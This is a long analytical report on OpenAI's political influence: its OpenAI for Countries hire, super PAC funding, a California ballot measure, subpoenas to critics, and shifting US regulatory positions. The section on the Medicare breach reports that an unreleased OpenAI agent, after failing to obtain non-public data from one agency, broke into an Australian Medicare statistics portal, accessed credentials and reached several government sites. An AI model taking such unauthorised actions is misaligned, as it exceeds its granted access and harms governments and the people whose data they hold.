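In December 2025 OpenAI appointed George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, to run OpenAI for Countries from London. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, said governments needed help understanding how AI fitted into their economic plans and public services, according to Bloomberg Government. Lehane gave Osborne a remit that, according to The Information, covered computing infrastructure, worker training, public services, and safety and cybersecurity standards.

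Osborne started in January 2026 and soon joined Lehane at the World Economic Forum in Davos to pitch the programme to officials. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), Osborne argues that many countries use only a fraction of what AI can already do and will fall behind if this continues. OpenAI's supporting research compares a typical ChatGPT user with one at the 95th percentile. The comparison is evidence that people use the product very differently, but heavier use does not always mean greater benefit, and OpenAI's remedy is for governments to adopt more of what it sells.

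Osborne's appointment added to a long-running British debate about former ministers taking jobs at companies. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, joined Meta in 2018, and the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a part-time adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. For two years after leaving office, former ministers must ask an official committee for advice about new jobs. The advice is not legally binding, so the committee could not stop Osborne in 2017 when he accepted the editorship of the Evening Standard before it had given its opinion.

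Critics want longer limits and real penalties. Defenders reply that strict bans would discourage capable people from entering politics. Osborne's move to OpenAI is a milder case than Sunak's, because he had been out of government for nine years and his party was in opposition. His contacts in Whitehall were probably less useful to OpenAI than his ability to get meetings with foreign finance ministers.

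### The Medicare breach

Australia tested whether these relationships would help when something went wrong. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages:

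- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it.
- On 15 September they confirmed the weakness in the portal.

The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government caused part of that delay, but OpenAI had also chosen a slow route by writing to an address open to anyone, even though it had a policy chief in Sydney and people who knew ministers. Either the security team did not involve the policy staff, or the policy staff did not see the need for a phone call. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach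 before they were ready.

ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had publicly criticised OpenAI for taking too long. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in to apologise again at a parliamentary inquiry, where Altman had declined to appear. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, judged that Kwon's seniority showed OpenAI was serious, but that Altman would have drawn more attention and had a better chance of persuading the public.

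Kwon said OpenAI had wanted more facts before telling anyone. He accepted that it should have informed the affected organisations sooner and gone through "all the right channels", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Its first email had said there was no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* later reported that the model had done so. Early reports can easily contain mistakes, which should be corrected quickly, but that risk does not justify delaying a report for weeks.

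Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such breaches. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also supported it and told the inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government within days. The government was already considering a reporting rule, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI would have found it hard to oppose mandatory reporting after a 29-day silence, but endorsing it may help the company shape the details.

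Three days after the hearing, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Lee was leaving after six months. The report relied on one anonymous source, who gave no reason for the departure, so a link to the hearing is unconfirmed despite the timing. OpenAI declined to comment. The company lost its most senior policy executive in the region just when it needed to repair its standing with a government there.

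The European Commission also made inquiries about OpenAI in 2026, and it has stronger legal powers than Australia. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was unreleased and under evaluation. OpenAI could therefore argue that similar incidents in Europe fall outside the Act, though Kwon's support in Sydney for mandatory reporting would make that awkward.

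## Campaign money, sponsored coalitions and disputes with critics

OpenAI's lobbying reports leave out the largest sums of American political money connected with the company, because the law treats influencing voters differently from influencing officials. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future in 2025, more than three times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from its registration in 2023 to June 2026.

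Leading the Future reports the Brockmans' donations to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). When it transfers some of that money to an affiliated super PAC for an advertisement against a candidate, both groups report the transfer, and the affiliate reports what it pays for the advertisement. OpenAI files nothing because the money never belonged to the company.

Some of the money is harder to trace. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the Campaign Legal Center had filed an FEC complaint accusing the super PAC's two main affiliates of sending more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. If the accusation is right, the affiliates' filings show which group paid for an advertisement but not who ultimately received the money.

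### Leading the Future's donors and methods

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Fortune (2025) named Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as its main backers, and reported that the group would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. The group wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. Republican strategist Zac Moffat and Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto run it.

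The super PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to FEC data in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investment firm's founders, had each given $25 million. Greg and Anna Brockman had each given $12.5 million, together about a third of the total. Smaller donors included the AI search company Perplexity and, according to NOTUS, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

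The group copied its methods from Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Lehane had helped set up. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) pointed out the resemblance in the week of the launch. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's approach as building an enormous fund, using it to punish candidates who wanted unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies or possible allies in both parties. The two networks also share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

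Like Fairshake, Leading the Future divides its campaigning by party. Think Big supports and opposes candidates in Democratic races, and American Mission does the same in Republican ones. A third affiliate, Building the Future, appeared late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had transferred $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission and had $31.5 million left, according to the tracker and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

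The division lets the same donors make opposite appeals to different voters. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found a Think Big advertisement that said Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. Koltai also found an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan mentions AI, so a voter could easily miss why an AI super PAC cared about the race.

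Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the industry created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. That may have been one motive, but investors in AI companies had plenty of other reasons to oppose state regulation.

### Brockman's money and OpenAI's

The Brockmans gave the money as individuals, as the filings show. Greg Brockman's entry names OpenAI only because donors must state their employer. The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Gizmodo, so their political giving in 2025 was not all about AI policy.

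In its statement of 1 June 2026, OpenAI said it had never donated to a super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political action committee. Leading the Future also denies receiving money from the company. The known filings support both denials.

Legislators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff did not always find the distinction convincing. Moore's article listed OpenAI itself among the donors. Shantanu Jain, a researcher at the company, welcomed the June statement because employees could now show it to congressional staff. This suggests the super PAC was already causing OpenAI trouble in Congress. Brockman also helps run the company and would probably lose money if a law reduced its value.

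One employee told Transformer that staff had raised the matter with the Global Affairs team and, at a tense meeting in May, pressed Lehane to explain the company's relationship with Leading the Future. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that Jason Kwon previewed the resulting statement for staff on 1 June.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction" and had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in all. The change became public only when The New York Times obtained the message, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The missing $25 million roughly accounts for the gap between the $100 million Leading the Future had advertised and the $75.8 million it had received by the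 end of June.

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 in July to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. Guardrails Alliance later credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal. Brockman's message supports this, but the pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Leading the Future had expected his second gift by the end of March and he was already late before employees confronted Lehane in May.

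### The dispute over Lehane's role

OpenAI denied controlling Leading the Future (LTF), writing in the June statement that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". According to the Revolving Door Project, The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane took part in "initial conversations" about the need to shape policies that suited the industry.

These accounts are compatible, because the newspaper described how the group began and OpenAI described how it operated later. A company spokesperson told Transformer that the founders had consulted Lehane in 2025 and that he had no current involvement. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". OpenAI's June statement mentions none of this, so employees would not have learned from it that Lehane, the head of Global Affairs, had helped the group at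 the start.

Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to help lead the super PAC. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. This is weaker evidence than a document or a named witness, although they could easily have denied a false story.

The strongest evidence for continuing influence comes from text messages by Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI. In May 2026 he told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI, and Leading the Future said that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, but even then, his messages suggest that someone near the top of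 the network didn't distinguish Brockman's money from the company's.

Leading the Future's positions moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. In 2025, the super PAC and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2026, Build American AI endorsed the Illinois safety law after OpenAI had done so, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI may have asked for these changes, or the super PAC may have been reacting to the same public hostility to AI as OpenAI was. Andreessen Horowitz, the super PAC's largest funder, still opposed most state regulation, and Leading the Future continued to support candidates who did too.

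The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, calls Leading the Future Lehane's "brainchild" and accuses OpenAI of lying about it. The Revolving Door Project describes setting up the super PAC as one of his first acts at OpenAI. Both groups go further than the evidence. Lehane had been at the company for at least a year when the super PAC launched, and advising its founders does not make him the main founder. Still, OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped start a group that the company's president then funded, so "in a personal capacity" does not fully describe the connection between OpenAI and the super PAC.

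OpenAI also condemned astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one, in its June statement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the accounts. Lehane had already distanced OpenAI in interviews from Leading the Future's tactics, and nobody has shown that his team knew about the accounts.

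### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, as its main target for 2026. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat that the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, about half of what Think Big had spent on all its races by early July.

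Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting Bores (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the network $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections.

Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, somewhat less than the total of Stan's figures, but either amount is remarkably large for one House primary.

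Bores lost in June with 35% of the vote, just over 4,000 votes behind Micah Lasher. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called this one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher might have won without the AI industry's help, since Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, had endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million to promote him.

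The result also did little to advance the industry's policies. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him close to winning. The attacks made Bores better known, but Calvin's explanation leaves out the $15 million of advertising supporting him, which also raised his profile.

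If the campaign was meant to frighten other politicians, it may have worked better than the result suggests. State legislators considering a strict AI bill now know that sponsoring it could bring $8 million in hostile advertising. But they also know that another network might spend almost twice as much in response, which Fairshake's targets in 2024 could not have counted on.

### The November results

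After the New York primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats where its candidate was very likely to win. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance specialists told him that the groups had realised how unpopular the industry was becoming.

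The network's largest spending in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who was supported by two of its super PACs. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts AI money in the race at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. White also reports that Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina's 1st District, where Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help her win the Republican nomination.

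*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million, most of it before November. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Democrats did well across the country, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost whatever their position on AI.

A simple win rate would overstate Leading the Future's success. White explains that industry super PACs often spend fairly small sums on near-certain winners, which earns some goodwill and improves their record. This spending can help the industry get meetings with members of Congress, but it doesn't change who is elected.

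Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The California child-safety measure

In California, OpenAI itself paid for a campaign, and its Global Affairs team was directly involved. The dispute began in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to protect children who use AI chatbots. Its sponsor was Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. A month later the group's founder, Jim Steyer, proposed a ballot initiative to revive the protections, according to Wikipedia's article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

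OpenAI responded with its own initiative. CalMatters (2026) found that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, whereas Common Sense Media's would have added bans on children using certain AI systems. Each included a clause under which the initiative with more "yes" votes would prevail. A parent who wanted safer chatbots might have voted for both, and OpenAI's milder version could then have cancelled the stricter one by getting more votes.

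The two sides avoided that contest on 9 January 2026 by agreeing on a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have amended the state constitution. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, it would have:

- required companies to use technology that estimates or checks users' ages
- barred chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance
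- given parents control over their children's use of AI
- banned advertising aimed at children

OpenAI accepted terms that went beyond its original proposal. In return, it gained a partner that parents were more likely to trust than an AI company, and it no longer had to campaign against a children's charity. Common Sense Media avoided an expensive fight that it might have lost. The deal resembles the agreements Lehane made with cities for Airbnb.

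In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state form for companies that give to political committees, the campaign committee's full name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Ann O'Leary, the vice president of global policy, signed the form on 22 January. The form also lists $61 billion, which appears to be capital that a parent company had put into OpenAI's subsidiary, not money for the campaign. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition and was its only funder as of April 2026.

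LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety advocates, including the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, argued that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. Critics also complained that the coalition had obscured OpenAI's sponsorship when it sought support from other groups. OpenAI had not hidden its sponsorship from the state, and anyone who looked up the committee could find it. But a children's charity invited by the "Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition" would be unlikely to expect that an AI company was paying for everything.

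The coalition also fits poorly with OpenAI's June statement, in which the company promised to make its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". OpenAI listed the kinds of political giving it had avoided, which did not include giving to ballot committees. The list was accurate, but it could have led readers to think that OpenAI had spent nothing on campaigns.

The measure did not reach voters in November 2026. The legislature instead passed SB 1119, the chatbot bill that OpenAI endorsed that September.

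### The subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI's lawyers, rather than its lobbyists, began its most damaging dispute with critics. Elon Musk sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI used the case to demand documents from organisations that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven, including Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the campaign group Ekō.

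In an American civil case, a party's lawyer can subpoena someone outside the lawsuit without asking a judge. If the recipient objects, the party that wants the documents must ask the court to enforce the subpoena. This is routine for a large company, but a nonprofit with a few employees may have to hire a lawyer just to find out what it can refuse.

Calvin wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to serve a subpoena, with demands addressed to both him and Encode. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53, the transparency bill that Encode was sponsoring. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, received a similarly broad demand that covered his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices, former employees and members of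 the public about OpenAI's restructuring.

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He and Johnston denied that Musk funded their groups. The request about SB 53 is the best evidence for Calvin's accusation, because a state bill on safety reports had little obvious connection with OpenAI's corporate structure. Calvin received the subpoena in August, the same month as Lehane's letter to Newsom.

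Kwon replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was involved. He described subpoenas as an ordinary part of litigation and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

Kwon's explanation justifies asking Encode about Musk and its donors. It is a less convincing reason for requesting private messages with legislators, and a weaker one still for requesting information from The Midas Project, which had not joined Musk's side of the case. A narrower request about funding would have answered most of the questions Kwon raised.

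No judge appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI was entitled to the SB 53 documents. Calvin said he did not hand them over, and that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in gathering evidence for the Musk case. There is no public evidence that Lehane's team asked for the subpoenas, although the team stood to gain from information about the bill's supporters.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, made the clearest objection from inside the company. He wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and said that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Achiam, who kept his job, also warned that OpenAI must not become a power that people feared instead of one they considered virtuous.

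## What OpenAI told the US government about regulation, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to consider licensing the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require government tests of the most capable models, but not to let the testers block a release. How much these positions conflict depends largely on which models each covered.

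### The licensing proposal of 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation of AI "essential". He said companies with the most powerful models should test them before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. He wanted a broad group of experts to set the safety standards and keep them up to date. He also asked governments to consider how to license such models worldwide, possibly with an international oversight body.

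To enforce the testing, Altman wanted the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". A licensing agency can refuse permission, whereas registration may only require a developer to tell the government what it is building. Altman was firmer in person, proposing an agency that could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to an account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that it could be a US agency or a global one.

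Altman did not define the threshold in his statement. Six days after the hearing, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave more detail in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and were most concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. They said projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would eventually need oversight by an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They gave "existential risk" as a reason to act early, and suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much capability could grow each year.

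They wanted no such rules for weaker systems. They thought companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which they called "burdensome". They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, therefore seems to have fallen below that threshold, so OpenAI would have needed no licence for anything it was selling. The Senate proposal may have had a lower threshold, because Altman presented it as a rule for powerful models rather than for superintelligence.

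The exemption, which depended on a model's capabilities rather than the size of the company that made it, partly answers the common objection that licensing protects large companies from competition. A start-up that built a tool for lawyers on a small model would have needed no licence. But a start-up that wanted to compete with OpenAI's best future models would have needed a licence as soon as its model crossed the threshold, and would have had fewer lawyers and less money than OpenAI to get it.

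In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to carry out internal and external security testing before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The commitments included much of the testing that Altman had recommended, but they did not create an agency, require licences or set a specific penalty for companies that broke them.

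OpenAI had moved away from licensing before the 2024 election. Jason Kwon asked for federal regulation instead of California's SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter opposing the bill, but he backed no federal bill that would have required safety tests.

### Preemption in return for voluntary testing

OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration. Chris Lehane opened it with Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag and limited cars to 4 miles an hour. He argued that such rules stunted the British car industry while America's grew. He left out the driving licences and federal safety standards that America later adopted, which would have supported a different conclusion about AI.

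The blueprint's main regulatory proposal was that developers who volunteered to work with the federal government on testing their models "would receive preemption from state-by-state regulations" on the same risks. For example, if a developer let federal experts check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, states could no longer enforce their own rules on that risk against the developer. The experts could recommend changes to the model, but the proposal would not have required the developer to make them.

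OpenAI did not deny that its models could be dangerous. It asked the government to share intelligence about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to give companies access to classified computers for testing. These dangers came mainly from criminals, terrorists and hostile states that might misuse a model, and OpenAI wanted the government's help with them more than it wanted rules.

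In Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint": Invest in AI to beat China* (2025), Lehane called AI an "infrastructure technology", like electricity, and said there was "a window to get all this right". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation read the blueprint as a pivot after the election. In its view, OpenAI now rejected government oversight and was "borrowing the language of the right" to do so. The timing and patriotic tone support this reading, although "rejected" is slightly too strong because OpenAI did call for nationwide rules. Its main proposal for frontier models, however, was voluntary.

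Lehane (2025) went further in a March 2025 submission to the White House for its AI Action Plan, proposing that developers work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that took part would receive easier access to government contracts and "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, although Governor Newsom had vetoed it months earlier, and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law. In an interview for Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), he defended the exchange by predicting that state reviews would be nowhere near as good as federal ones. Federal reviewers may have more expertise, but developers could have declined their review, unlike the requirements of a state law.

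### China and copyright

Lehane built most of the March submission around competition with China. He thought that R1, the model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, was at best equal to several American models but showed that America's lead was narrowing. He also argued that state laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies, which would then bear costs that their Chinese competitors avoided.

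Lehane made a similar argument about copyright. Fair use is the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Lehane argued that it covers AI training because models learn patterns from works and do not replicate them for the public. He said Chinese developers would use the same works regardless of the law, so if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He asked the government to stop less innovative countries from imposing their copyright rules on American AI companies, and to weigh in on American court cases where important principles were at risk.

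In its copyright argument, OpenAI did not address the possibility that American developers could be required to pay for the works, which would raise their costs but not necessarily deprive them of the data. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI already trained its models partly on licensed content.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* accused technology companies of using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies. The dates support this criticism on preemption. OpenAI had already asked for preemption a week before R1 came out, and DeepSeek gave Lehane a new argument for it.

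Lehane departed from Republican opinion on exports of advanced AI chips. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for these exports. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and remove limits on how much computing power those countries could buy. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted to scrap the whole rule.

### Altman's return to the Senate

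Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, on 8 May 2025. In his opening statement, Cruz described audits, risk assessments and certifications as burdens copied from Europe, and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Altman had asked for rules of this kind in 2023.

Altman (2025) predicted in *Testimony of Sam Altman* that OpenAI would reach AGI during Trump's term. He wrote that its full potential "won't be realized unless it's safe" and that it would create new risks. He mentioned OpenAI's own testing but proposed no safety rules. Most of the statement was about the benefits of AI, the need for data centres, and competition between democratic and authoritarian AI.

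Accounts differ on what Altman then called "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes the rejected idea as a requirement that developers vet their systems before release. In the account that thezvi quotes, it is a requirement for government approval. The difference matters because opposing any required vetting would also have meant abandoning the testing that Altman recommended in 2023. He was probably opposing government approval, since he had just praised OpenAI's own testing in his written statement and Cruz had been attacking government control.

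Altman was also the least enthusiastic of the four witnesses about official standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for AI. The other three, including Microsoft's president, said yes. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, thought he was suggesting that the industry could work out the right standards itself.

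He accepted that there must be "some guardrails", agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk, and favoured one federal approach over separate state rules. Fortune (2025) quoted him as wanting "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

Altman justified this position by the need to compete globally. He told the senators that companies needed legal clarity about how they could train models and offer services, and that the government should treat AI much as it had treated the early internet. In thezvi's view, Altman was mainly representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes", which had changed greatly in two years. Altman's testimony supports that guess, since he told the committee that Cruz's remarks had inspired him and departed from his script to tell a story about growing up with the internet.

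Altman's 2025 answer was compatible with his earlier view of GPT-4, but he had stopped asking for the part of the 2023 proposal that would have restricted OpenAI most. In 2023 he and his co-founders had also compared the AI of the day to the internet, and had wanted licences only for AI above a much higher capability threshold. He could have told Cruz that requiring approval would be disastrous for current models but necessary for later ones. He does not seem to have made that distinction, even though he expected AGI within four years.

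### Binding rules return in 2026

OpenAI took up safety rules again in April 2026, in the industrial policy paper best known for its proposals for a public wealth fund and a 32-hour week. On its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI warned that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as AI moved toward superintelligence. The paper's ideas included audits, incident reporting and plans for containing dangerous models.

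An article in Tech Policy Press pointed out that SB 1047, the bill OpenAI had opposed in 2024, also provided for audits, incident reporting and a public computing cluster similar to OpenAI's new proposals for wider access to AI. One sympathetic explanation discussed in the article is that OpenAI had objected to a state making such rules, not to the rules themselves. Kwon's 2024 letter partly fits this explanation, but he did not ask Congress for equivalent rules.

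A second article in Tech Policy Press dismissed the paper as "corporate reputation management", citing the lobbying records of OpenAI and Microsoft. It is reasonable to be sceptical of promises that are so easy to make. But Microsoft's lobbying is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because the two companies often want different things.

Lehane was open about the political motive. In a May interview with Axios, he worried that "bad politics" could crush AI companies if they did not share the wealth they created, and he mentioned Alaska, which shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. "People need to feel like they're gonna have a piece of this," he said. According to Axios, he still thought companies needed light regulation and government contracts. He suggested a public-private hybrid to manage this mutual dependence, but the idea remained vague. Its design would matter because a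 body that both buys from OpenAI and regulates it might be reluctant to harm its supplier.

### The June blueprint

OpenAI made its most detailed request for federal regulation in early June 2026. In a 1 June statement about the super PAC Leading the Future, it said it supported "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems" and "strong safety standards". Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the next day, explained how it wanted the government to put these into practice.

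Under the blueprint, the law would require frontier developers to:

- assess their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control
- publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report critical safety incidents
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- protect employees who report serious concerns

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would also have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. A developer would hand over a finished model, and CAISI would test its abilities and safeguards by a legal deadline and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI said CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked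 staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The provision for missed deadlines could make the tests less mandatory. CAISI would keep missing deadlines if Congress gave it too little money, and developers could then keep releasing untested models. To prevent this, OpenAI wanted Congress to fund CAISI, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers before the tests became compulsory. Altman asked for more money for AI testing when he visited Congress that month.

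In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi), the commentator Shakeel notes that OpenAI did not make clear what should happen if tests show a model is too dangerous to release. Read literally, the blueprint would let the developer release the model anyway, publish CAISI's warning and face any legal consequences later. These could include penalties for breaking safety rules and lawsuits from people the model had harmed.

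OpenAI did not explain in the blueprint why CAISI should have no veto. It wrote only that developers should remain responsible for deployment decisions and be held accountable through transparency and reporting requirements. Letting the developer alone decide whether to release a model that government experts consider dangerous is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards. There are reasonable arguments against a veto, since a small, new agency could well be slow or mistaken, and a government could misuse a veto to punish a company it disliked.

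The day after the date on the blueprint, OpenAI (2026) published a wider policy agenda. It repeated the call for required CAISI evaluations and endorsed the frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois. It also supported independent audits of companies' protections for teenagers, and electricity charges that make data centres pay the extra costs they create. OpenAI promised to work with officials on long-term economic policy ideas such as public wealth funds and tax changes.

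Trump had just signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing before release. OpenAI called the order "another important step forward" in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), but it was also asking Congress for stricter rules than the White House had chosen. These positions are compatible, because voluntary tests could give CAISI practice before compulsory ones began.

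### Which positions reversed

The table compares OpenAI's main statements on rules for its most capable models. "Conditional" means OpenAI accepted a measure only if it was voluntary, in return for something else, or after another step. "Silent" means OpenAI took no clear position. "Support" under liability means OpenAI wanted developers to remain accountable for severe harm, and under catastrophic risk it means OpenAI wanted government action to prevent such harm.

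| Statement | Permission before release | Outside testing | Liability | Preemption of state law | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written Senate testimony, May 2023 | Support | Support | Silent | Silent | Support |
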